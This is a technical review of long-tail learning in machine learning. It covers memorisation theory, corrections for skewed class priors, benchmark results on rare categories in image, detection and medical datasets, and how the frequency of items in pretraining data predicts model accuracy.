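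Feldman treats each category as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. The learning algorithm isn't told how common each subpopulation is. If a subpopulation appears only once among n training examples, its frequency may be around 1/n, in which case similar cases will probably turn up later. Or the example may be an outlier so rare that nothing like it will appear again. Because one example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, an algorithm has to fit the useless single examples to benefit from the useful ones.

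In the simplest version of the model, each subpopulation is a single item and all labels are correct. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of an item, and E is the average over the frequencies an item might have. Since an item with frequency α occurs exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), τ is the average true frequency of an item that has occurred once (a singleton). Getting one singleton wrong therefore adds τ to the model's error on average.

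Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 items and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong, which adds 0.47 × 17% × 0.9, or about 7 points, to its error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, because the Good-Turing estimate is that 17% of future cases will be unseen items, and guesses on those are wrong nine times in ten. The best algorithm in this setting makes errors only on unseen items.

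Ignoring singletons adds substantial error only if many items have frequencies near 1/n. If the rare items are all much rarer than that, the training set can be full of singletons and a model can ignore every one of them with almost no increase in error. Feldman also has to assume that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation, and that a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label. Fitting a singleton helps less when its label is less certain.

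These assumptions are hard to check directly, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested what follows from them. They define how far a model has memorised the label of a training example as

memorisation = P(correct when the example is in the training set) − P(correct when it is left out)

Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, because leaving out examples one at a time would have required millions of training runs. They then compared the models trained on a given image with those trained without it. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They used the same comparison to measure the influence of each training image on each test image.

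On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost by removing the same number of random images. The evidence from individual pairs of images is stronger. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same category by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended on only one training image.

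CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, almost 9% of the test set. Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained. Over 100 runs, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all the loss. So most of these training images helped with very few test images, as the theory predicts.

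Some of the pairs are artefacts. When the influence exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below that level, and those pairs mostly showed similar but separate scenes. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites its results as further support. According to the survey, however, it is unclear how far the theoretical need for memorisation applies to typical datasets.

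If Feldman is right, anything that limits memorisation should hurt rare cases most. Differential privacy is a training method that limits memorisation by restricting how much any single example can affect the model. Feldman cites a classifier of house numbers whose accuracy was 92.8% with ordinary training and 82.7% with differential privacy. On handwritten digits, which vary less, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98%.

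Grouping items by category count may miss the rare cases in this theory. An unusual photograph of a bicycle belongs to a rare subpopulation, but an evaluator who counts labels will put it in the head with the other bicycles.

### Skewed priors and the decision rule

A model can also do badly on rare categories that it has learned to recognise. Suppose that 99% of training images belong to a common category and 1% to a rare one. A new image x has features that are 20 times as likely in the rare category as in the common one. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the prior probabilities, the shares of the two categories:

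P(common | x) / P(rare | x) = [P(x | common) / P(x | rare)] × [P(common) / P(rare)] = (1/20) × (99/1) = 99/20

The common category is still more probable, at 99/119, or 83%. A classifier that picks the more probable category will choose the rare one only when the evidence favours it by more than 99 to 1. This policy is right for overall accuracy if future images have the same mix, but poor for category-balanced accuracy, because it misclassifies most rare images to avoid misclassifying a small fraction of common ones.

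Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derive a correction. The best rule for category-balanced accuracy is to choose the category y under which the image is most likely, the one with the highest P(x | y). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(y | x) / P(y), so one can divide the classifier's probabilities by the training shares. A neural network computes a score called a logit, f_y(x), for each category, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Division then becomes subtraction:

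choose the y with the largest f_y(x) − τ log π_y

π_y is the share of category y in the training data. The constant τ (unrelated to Feldman's) is 1 if the network's probabilities are accurate, and otherwise one can tune it. In the example, the logits could be ln 99 = 4.60 for the common category and ln 20 = 3.00 for the rare one. Subtracting ln 0.99 and ln 0.01 gives 4.61 and 7.60, and the rare category wins.

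One can apply this correction to a finished network, or build the same offsets into the loss so that the network learns adjusted scores. Menon and colleagues tried both on four image datasets. The table gives the balanced error (100% minus category-balanced accuracy) with τ = 1.

| Dataset | No adjustment | Adjusted after training | Adjusted during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, made long-tailed | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
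| CIFAR-100, made long-tailed | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

The first and second columns of results use the same network and differ only in the final comparison of scores. The gain of 3 to 5 points between them comes from the decision rule, so a low tail score alone doesn't show that a network represents rare categories poorly. Experiments that keep a network's features and retrain only its last layer are also relevant here. The decision rule could matter for Van Horn and Perona's results, because their classifiers would have applied priors from skewed training data to a balanced test.

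However, most of the balanced error remains after the correction. Poor representations may not explain all of it, because the correction also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities it starts from. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the classifier must at least be well calibrated on the training distribution, and neural networks often aren't. Using the best value of τ instead of 1 reduced the error on CIFAR-10 further, to 19.1%.

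The derivation also assumes that the images in a category look alike in training and test. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that this can fail in the tail, where a handful of training images may not be representative. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proves that when a linear classifier keeps training after it has fitted every example, adding offsets to the loss is not enough to shift the boundary between categories properly, and the scores also need rescaling.

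### Arbitrary and rule-governed items

Adjusting a model's scores cannot supply information the model never had. If the training data don't mention someone's birthday, the model has no reason to prefer one date over another. When a fact is missing from the training data, the model can do better than guessing only if it can work out the answer from other items.

An arbitrary item, such as a person's birthday, can't be predicted from other items. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives a bound for arbitrary facts, in which the number of training examples a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts. A rule-governed item follows a pattern that a model can learn from other items, so the model may get it right without having seen it. Feldman's theory has the same distinction, since a model needs to memorise a label only when it can't predict the label from the rest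 of the data.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of an error that has little to do with missing facts. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so R1 likely did better because it could apply the rule for counting letters. Training V3 on more mentions of the word might not have fixed the error.

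Many items are partly arbitrary and partly predictable from other items. The name of a rare bird is arbitrary, but the model can learn from common birds what wings and beaks look like. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases. It is unclear whether the same training suits both arbitrary facts and rules. Miao and Kearns leave open whether the repetition that reduced false biographies would help or harm the learning of rules such as arithmetic.

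Frequency should therefore matter most for arbitrary information and least where a shared rule covers the rare items, as in the grammar tests with rare words. Skewed priors can lower accuracy on rare items of either kind, but adjusting the model's scores for the skew should then recover much of the loss. If a gap remains after that adjustment for arbitrary facts but not for rule-governed items, the likely cause is missing or poorly learned information. If it remains for rule-governed items too, the model has probably not learned the rule well enough to apply it beyond common cases.

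## Results on labelled categories with known training counts

Labelled benchmarks come with the exact number of training images in each category, so they allow the cleanest comparison of accuracy on common and rare categories, although the comparison is still observational. The counts leave out images a network saw in earlier training. This omission was minor for most networks in 2019, but it matters a great deal for the models that now score highest on these benchmarks.

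### The first results on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT

Liu and colleagues made ImageNet-LT and Places-LT by cutting down existing image collections so that category sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a standard long-tailed curve. ImageNet-LT has about 115,800 images. Places-LT has 365 kinds of scene, with between 5 and 4,980 images each. Liu and colleagues give its total size as 184,500 images, but *Towards Heterogeneous Long-tailed Learning* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) lists 62,500. A category is rare in these datasets because the researchers kept few images of it, and it may be common elsewhere.

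The test sets are balanced, so each category counts equally. The published scores imply that about one in seven ImageNet-LT categories is in the lowest bucket, with fewer than 20 training images each. Together these categories have little more than 2% of the training images. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, a network could fail on all of them and lose only about 2 points of overall accuracy. However, balancing the test set also lowers the network's score on rare categories, because its priors reflect the skewed training data.

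Liu and colleagues first trained a plain ResNet-10, a small image classifier, on ImageNet-LT. It scored 40.9% on categories with more than 100 training images, 10.7% on the middle group and 0.4% on the group with the fewest images. On Places-LT they used a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet, which scored 45.9%, 22.4% and 0.36% on the same three groups. Random guessing among the 365 scenes would score 0.27%, so this network did little better than chance on the rarest scenes.

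Their own method stores an average feature vector for every category and adds a mixture of these vectors to the features of each new image, so that the model can use what it learned from common categories to recognize rare ones. On ImageNet-LT, it raised the tail score to 18.5% and the head score to 43.2%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested whether a network with very low accuracy on rare categories can't tell those categories apart or just rarely predicts them. Most of an image classifier turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer uses these features to compute a score for each category.

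They first trained the whole network in the ordinary way, drawing every image equally often. Then they froze the features, reset the last layer and trained it alone for another 10 passes, this time drawing every *category* equally often. They also tried a version with no second round of training. In an ordinary network, the last layer's weight vector for a category tends to be longer if the category has more training images, which favours common categories. Kang and colleagues divided each vector by a power of its own length:

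new weights = w / ‖w‖^p, with p = 0.7 on ImageNet-LT

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT for ResNeXt-50, a larger network than the one Liu and colleagues used.

| Training method | Over 100 images | 20–100 | Under 20 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network, images drawn equally | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Whole network, categories drawn equally | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
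| Images drawn equally, then last layer retrained | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Images drawn equally, then last layer rescaled | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |

Rescaling the last layer quadrupled the tail score without changing the features or adding data. So the original network's features could already distinguish many of the rare categories, but its last layer used them poorly. This agrees with the gains Menon and colleagues later got by adjusting a finished network's scores.

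The second and third rows have the same head accuracy, but their tail scores differ by 12 points. Drawing categories equally from the start therefore seems to produce worse features, perhaps because the network trains repeatedly on the same few images of each rare category. In a related test, Kang and colleagues retrained the entire network, instead of just the last layer, with balanced sampling, and overall accuracy was about 3 points lower.

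Retraining the last layer improved accuracy most in the tail, but the middle bucket contributed more to the gain in overall accuracy because it has more than three times as many categories. A reader who saw only the overall rise from 44.4% to 49.6% could not tell that tail accuracy had more than tripled.

Kang and colleagues suggest that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features. In their ImageNet-LT results, however, a 28-point gap remains between head and tail even after rescaling. Their experiment shows that ordinary sampling gave the best features of the methods they tried, but not that those features are as good for rare categories as for common ones. A handful of images may also be too few to place a category's boundary correctly, however good the features are.

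The results on iNaturalist, a naturally skewed collection of 8,142 species, fit their suggestion better. An ordinary network scored 72.2% on the head and 57.2% on the tail before rescaling, and 65.6% and 65.9% after. It isn't clear why the gap closed there and not on ImageNet-LT. iNaturalist has almost four times as many images, and its species may share more features than ImageNet's assorted objects do, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

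### Finding rare objects in LVIS

LVIS is a harder task, because a model must find and outline each object as well as name it. The score is average precision (AP). For each category, the evaluator ranks the model's detections by confidence and works down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP averages precision over different recall levels. The overall score is the mean AP over categories, so it already gives every category equal weight. This report gives AP on a scale from 0 to 100.

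Gupta and colleagues began with Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, and kept the usual settings for COCO, a dataset with 80 categories of common objects. Its average precision (AP) was 25.3 on frequent categories, 10.9 on common ones and 0.8 on rare ones. Some of this failure came from the settings, which discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.05. Detections of rare objects usually had low confidence. Removing that cutoff and allowing 300 detections per image instead of 100 raised rare AP to 3.2, averaged over five training runs, and nearly doubled AP on common categories.

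They then changed the training with *repeat factor sampling*, which shows the detector images of rare objects more often. If f_c is the fraction of training images that contain category c, then

category repeat factor: r_c = max(1, √(t / f_c))

image repeat factor: r_i = the largest r_c among the categories in image i

The threshold t sets the frequency below which images are repeated. With t = 0.001, repetition applies to categories in fewer than 0.1% of images, which was 829 of the 1,230. The training set had about 57,000 images, so a category that appears in 10 of them gets a repeat factor of 2.4, and one that appears in a single image gets 7.5. Because of the square root, a category that is a hundred times rarer gets only ten times the repetition.

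Rare AP rose from 3.2 to 13.4, while frequent AP fell from 27.7 to 27.1. Stronger repetition gave lower rare AP, 9.8 with t = 0.01 and 8.5 when Gupta and colleagues drew all categories equally often, which also reduced frequent AP to 22.3. Differences of a point or so in rare AP mean little, because its standard deviation across the five runs was 0.8, against 0.07 for frequent AP, and the scoring of rare categories has its own flaws.

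### What pretraining on web images changed

Networks that learn only from ImageNet-LT have improved since 2019 but still do much worse on the tail than on the head. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), the best network trained from scratch scored 66.3% on the head, 39.6% on the tail and 57.0% overall. Wang and colleagues compared 18 training methods on 17 datasets and found none that consistently beat the others across tasks.

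The largest gains have come from starting with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. In the same 2026 comparison, the best version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet-LT scored 81.8% on the head and 74.6% on the tail, a gap of 7 points, compared with 27 for the network trained from scratch. On iNaturalist, fine-tuned CLIP did better on the tail (82.3%) than on the head (77.4%). Pretraining doesn't account for all of the improvement, since this version of CLIP also has a different architecture from the networks trained from scratch.

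CLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning, by comparing each image with the names of the categories. Used this way, it scored 59.7% on ImageNet-LT in *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), compared with 57.0% for the network trained on the benchmark's own images. A category with five images in ImageNet-LT may have had thousands in CLIP's training data, so the benchmark's counts don't show how common each category was in CLIP's training.

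*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that fine-tuned CLIP results don't show meaningful progress on long-tail learning, because CLIP has already seen many examples of the tail categories. That seems right if progress means learning better from a few examples, but it is less persuasive if progress means recognising the categories, which the models can now plainly do. The paper also describes CLIP's training data as balanced, which goes too far, because captioned web images have a long tail too.

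A benchmark's tail may be easier than its head for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on it. *Unleashing the Power of Vision-Language Models for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Visual Recognition* (2025) tested CLIP without fine-tuning on VOC-LT and COCO-LT, two long-tailed datasets whose images can have several labels. On VOC-LT, mean AP was 97.0 for the tail and 63.6 for the head. On COCO-LT, it was 68.5 for the tail and 35.7 for the head. The skew in these datasets can't explain the difference, because CLIP had not trained on their labelled images.

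The labelled images still help in some cases. CLIP without fine-tuning scores 38.3% on Places-LT, while *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) lists a fine-tuned model at 51.5%. On the tail alone, the method in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reaches 53.8%, which is higher than the plain 2019 network's score on the head.

### Rare categories in LVIS today

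The same change has happened in object detection. An *open-vocabulary detector* looks for whatever categories a user names in text, including ones for which it had no labelled examples. One common test, OV-LVIS, removes the labels of all 337 rare categories from training (*LV-OSD*, 2026), leaving only the labels of the 866 common and frequent ones. *ExDet* (2026) reports results on this test. Other tests allow no LVIS labels in training. *VL-SAM-v3* (Liu, Lin and Wang, 2026) compares many detectors under that condition, including LLMDet and Meta's SAM 3.

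| Detector | Rare AP | Common AP | Frequent AP | Overall AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask R-CNN, COCO settings (2019) | 0.8 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 14.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, repeat factor sampling (2019) | 13.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| LLMDet, large version | 31.6 | 38.8 | 50.2 | 42.0 |
| ExDet, best version | 40.1 | 37.0 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| SAM 3 | 54.9 | 51.1 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The rows come from different releases of LVIS and use slightly different forms of AP, so comparing buckets within a row is safer than comparing rows. Rare AP is higher than overall AP for ExDet, SAM 3 and the large model in *VL-DINO* (2026), which scores 41.8 on rare categories and 40.2 overall. However, some models still do worse on rare categories. LLMDet scores almost 19 points lower on them than on frequent ones, and the largest detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), a family built for speed, scores 27.5 on rare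 categories and 29.9 overall when given text prompts.

A detector could do best on categories for which it had no labels because CLIP's training data may have included many images of them. A rare category in LVIS appears in at most 10 of about 100,000 training images, or one in 10,000. At that rate, the object would appear in about 40,000 of CLIP's 400 million images, though the true number could be higher or lower. LVIS consists of everyday scenes, in which an unusual object turns up only by chance, whereas people who post photos on the web often photograph such an object on purpose and name it in the caption. Some of the 337 categories are probably rare on the web too, but the LVIS buckets can't show which ones.

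An experiment by Liu, Lin and Wang supports the idea that the weaker detectors lack visual information about rare objects. They built a store of features from labelled image regions, leaving out images that overlapped with the LVIS test sets. For each category, their system retrieves the closest matches and uses them to guide the detector. With LLMDet as the base detector, rare AP rose from 31.6 to 39.7, while frequent AP stayed at 50.2. They also trained the detector further, so retrieval may not account for the whole gain.

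### Chest X-rays

Medical images are a useful check because web pretraining is less likely to have covered them. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams trained models to identify 30 findings in chest X-rays. Software extracted the labels for the 142,928 training images from written reports, but radiologists reviewed the labels for the 1,400 test images. A second task covered six rare findings for which the teams could use no labelled examples.

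Dong and colleagues sorted the findings into normal, common (more than 10% of cases), medium (1–10%), rare (0.1–1%) and very rare (less than 0.1%). Performance fell consistently as frequency fell. If these percentages refer to the training set, a "rare" finding has between about 140 and 1,400 images, which would put it in the most frequent group of ImageNet-LT. A few hundred examples may be enough to recognise a kind of object but too few to recognise a faint shadow on a lung, particularly when some labels are wrong.

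The best team's mean AP was 0.585 on the 30 known findings and 0.432 on the six unseen ones. The difference in ability is larger than these figures suggest, because a model that ranks images at random gets an AP about equal to the share of images with the finding, and this share was higher for the unseen findings. In the leaderboards in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), teams whose rankings were no better than chance scored about 0.06 on the known findings and 0.17 on the unseen ones. For the same reason, AP tends to fall with rarity even when a model ranks rare and common findings equally well, so a decline in AP across frequency groups overstates the decline in ability.

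The leaderboard results also depend on the decision rule. The winning team ranked images best, but the third-placed team had a higher F1 score (0.45 against 0.35), which combines precision and recall at a fixed confidence cutoff. As with the first LVIS detector, a model can rank cases well and still miss many of them at the cutoff.

Chen and Su report exact scores by bucket for a different set of chest X-rays, which comes from the US National Institutes of Health and lacks the challenge's expert labels. They fine-tuned CLIP normally and then with logit adjustment, the correction for skewed priors, built into training.

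| Fine-tuned CLIP | Head | Middle | Tail | Overall accuracy | Category-balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 11.1% |
| With logit adjustment | 15.6% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Logit adjustment halved overall accuracy and nearly doubled category-balanced accuracy. The test set keeps the natural mix of findings, so someone choosing by overall accuracy alone would pick the model that never identified a tail category correctly. Pretraining didn't help on these X-rays, and networks trained from scratch did slightly better on both averages. On photographs of skin lesions, however, fine-tuned CLIP with logit adjustment reached 72.4% category-balanced accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a network trained from scratch with the same adjustment. Chen and Su attribute the poor results on X-rays to how much X-rays differ from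 the images CLIP was trained on.

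## Results from counting pretraining data

The counts in ImageNet-LT and LVIS are of little use for studying models trained on web data, so researchers have searched the web data itself and compared the number of matches for each item with a model's accuracy on that item. Accuracy rises with the count in nearly all of these studies. It is less certain how quickly the gap between common and rare items shrinks as models get larger, or how much of the trend is due to frequency itself.

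### Trivia questions

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of language models whose training text is public. The BLOOM models have between 560 million and 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and the GPT-Neo models have between 125 million and 20 billion. Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by the test question. A model's answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one on the answer list.

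On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000. The trend was similar for GPT-Neo, and for both model families on a second question set, Natural Questions. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so small models miss many common facts as well as rare ones.

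The document counts are rough, but counting errors would normally weaken a trend rather than create one. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses a stricter count, with a language model verifying that each document really contains the answer. It tested nanochat, a small open language model, and counted documents in FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of web pages. Nanochat's accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones.

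### Captioned images

Parashar and colleagues counted captions in LAION-400M and LAION-2B, two open collections of captioned web images, and tested OpenCLIP models trained on them. The models did better on ImageNet categories with more captions. OpenAI's original CLIP is similarly uneven, scoring 60–80% on ImageNet overall, depending on the version, but below 10% on more than ten of the 1,000 categories, including "night snake".

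Larger systems also failed on the night snake. The visual chatbots GPT-4V and LLaVA failed to recognise it, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL failed to draw it. The night snake is only one animal, but Parashar and colleagues also found the link between caption counts and accuracy on eight other benchmarks.

Balancing a dataset by capping common items doesn't remove the tail, because a cap can't add pictures that nobody has posted. The training set for MetaCLIP, another model of the same kind, was built from images matching 500,000 search phrases, with at most 20,000 images kept per phrase. The average phrase still had only about 1,200 images, and more than half had fewer than 50.

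In a broader study, Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests appeared in five training collections of between 3 million and 400 million images. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, 10 of them CLIP models and 24 of them text-to-image generators. In all 16 of their main plots, performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count.

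The evidence is stronger for the CLIP models than for the image generators, because the CLIP plots show how often the model named an image correctly or retrieved the right one. The generator plots show an automatic score for how attractive the pictures are, and an attractive picture can show the wrong object. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for automatic scores of how well pictures match their prompts, and for human ratings. Each point on the plots is an average over many concepts, so a single concept's count predicts its accuracy less well than the smooth lines suggest.

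They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, with about 130,000 images spread evenly across them. The 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for stronger models, with each additional point on ImageNet corresponding to about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because the rare concepts include animals such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which would be hard to tell from their relatives even with plenty of pictures.

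### What a log-linear trend costs

A trend is log-linear if accuracy follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy = a + b × log10(n)

The slope b is the number of percentage points gained each time the count grows tenfold. BLOOM-176B went from 25% to about 55% over three tenfold increases, so b is about 10 and a is about 15. This table shows how much the count would have to grow for further gains if accuracy followed that line exactly.

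| Relevant documents | Accuracy | More documents needed for the next 10 points | Gain from one more document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25% | 90 | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 35% | 900 | 0.04 points |
| 1,000 | 45% | 9,000 | 0.004 points |
| 10,000 | 55% | 90,000 | 0.0004 points |

Each gain of 10 points requires ten times as many new documents as the previous gain. Udandarao and colleagues therefore describe the models' need for data as exponential. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that collecting, for example, five times as much text would help only a little, and on this line it would add 7 points.

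Rare items also need the fewest additional documents to improve. Ninety more documents raise accuracy by 10 points for an item that has 10, but by only 0.04 points for an item that has 10,000. Finding them is difficult, because ninety more documents about an obscure subject may not exist.

Collecting more of the same text would leave the gap between rare and common items unchanged. If every count grew tenfold, accuracy on an item with 10 documents would rise from 25% to 35%, and on one with 10,000 from 55% to 65%. Overall accuracy would rise by 10 points, but the rare item would still be 30 points behind. The line can't stay straight forever, since it would pass 100% at about 300 million documents. Once accuracy on common items levels off near 100%, more data can start to narrow the gap.

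### Do larger models fix it?

Kandpal and colleagues also plotted accuracy against model size. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the BLOOM models' accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human annotators or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives a smaller figure, 10^15, as an example of the scale required.

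Both figures are long extrapolations. The BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size, and 10^18 parameters is more than five million times the size of the largest. The line also describes bigger models trained on the same text, but developers can also change the text.

Two studies from 2026 offer an indirect check, using much larger models and other kinds of obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models about 1,400 facts at seven levels of obscurity. Li used six reference models to define the levels. For example, a question belongs to level 3 if a 32-billion-parameter model answers it correctly but a 7.6-billion-parameter model does not.

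Across 93 open-weight models with known sizes, average accuracy rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the gain varied widely by level. It was 7 points at level 1, where most models already do well, 30 points at level 4, and 2 points at level 7. Within a level, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It stays flat while models are too small to have learned the facts, then rises steeply, then flattens near the top. A straight line fitted to the first flat stretch greatly overestimates the model size needed, which may have happened with BLOOM.

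OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the level 6 questions, which the trillion-parameter reference model had missed. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, but Li estimates it from the score on this test at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even the top of that range is about 1/66 of 10^15.

This doesn't refute the extrapolation outright, because Li's levels depend on which models could answer each question, not on counts in training data. Level 6 also contains only questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, so we would expect a strong model to know many of them. The questions Gemini missed are in level 7, where the best models reached 22–28%, partly by guessing.

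Li's results support the idea that rare facts take up parameters. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of a given size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked whether the references were real, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the combined score, which runs from 0 to 1:

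score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 × log10(P) + 0.46 × log10(S) − 5.19

Model size and the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, together explained 60% of the variation in scores. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

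The largest model of known size was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, though the coefficients they publish give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below 10^15 parameters.

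The comparison between those two topics probably exaggerates the effect of frequency. To list ten relevant works on a topic with only 32, a model has to name almost a third of the literature, while for climate change it can pick ten famous papers. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between DeepSeek V4 Pro's score and the number of works was 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the model's high scores on most topics.

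The newer results suggest that Kandpal and colleagues were right that larger models learn rarer facts, but greatly overestimated how large the models must be. They seem to need trillions or tens of trillions of parameters rather than quadrillions. Confirming this for the original questions would require running the newer models on them and counting the relevant documents in those models' training data.

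### Eight models trained on the same text

BLOOM and GPT-Neo learned from different collections of text, so comparing them mixes the effect of the model with that of the data. Christoph and colleagues avoided this by training eight small models, four architectures in two sizes each, on the same text, about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy on their multiple-choice questions, split by how often the fact occurred.

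| Model | Parameters | Fewer than 1,024 occurrences | 1,024 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, small | 209 million | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, medium | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama, small | 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama, medium | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM, small | 247 million | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| xLSTM, medium | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba-2, small | 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% |
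| Mamba-2, medium | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% |

Christoph and colleagues conclude that the models perform similarly on frequent facts and differ notably on infrequent ones. The table only partly supports this. The best and worst models are 9.3 points apart on frequent facts and 6.5 points apart on infrequent ones. The 6.5-point gap is larger relative to the low scores on infrequent facts, but in absolute terms the models are no closer together on frequent facts. The same is true on a larger version of the test.

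The effect of size is more consistent. Within every architecture, the larger model did better on the less frequent facts, by 2.4 to 3.7 points. On the frequent facts, the larger Llama and Mamba-2 models did worse than the smaller ones. The eight models don't rank strictly by size, however, since the small Llama model beat the medium GPT-2 and xLSTM models on the less frequent facts with little more than half their parameters.

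The cutoff at 1,024 occurrences is also awkward. The overall scores imply that only about 3% of the test facts are on the frequent side, so chance could explain some of the reversals there. The other 97% occur anywhere from zero to about a thousand times, which is too broad a range to represent the long tail. Christoph and colleagues also used finer buckets, and the larger models did better in those up to about 128 occurrences. All eight models have fewer than half a billion parameters, so it's an open question whether the pattern holds at the sizes people use.

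### Borrowing counts from another corpus

Counts from a public collection can substitute for counts from secret training data because both are drawn from the same web. A subject that people write about a lot appears often in all such collections.

Counts from different datasets agree less when the datasets' creators chose their material differently. Kandpal and colleagues' counts of relevant documents have rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among the four broad text collections, but 0.87 to 0.91 between those collections and Wikipedia. Among the image-caption datasets that Udandarao and colleagues studied, the lowest correlation (0.63) is between LAION-400M, which has raw web captions, and CC-3M, whose creators removed proper nouns.

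Parashar and colleagues tested this more directly. Their LAION counts also correlated with accuracy for CLIP and MetaCLIP, even though both models were trained on private data. Counts from public data are therefore good enough to identify the items on which a model is likely to do poorly. They can still be badly wrong for a particular item, for instance if a developer bought a specialist archive in which it is common.

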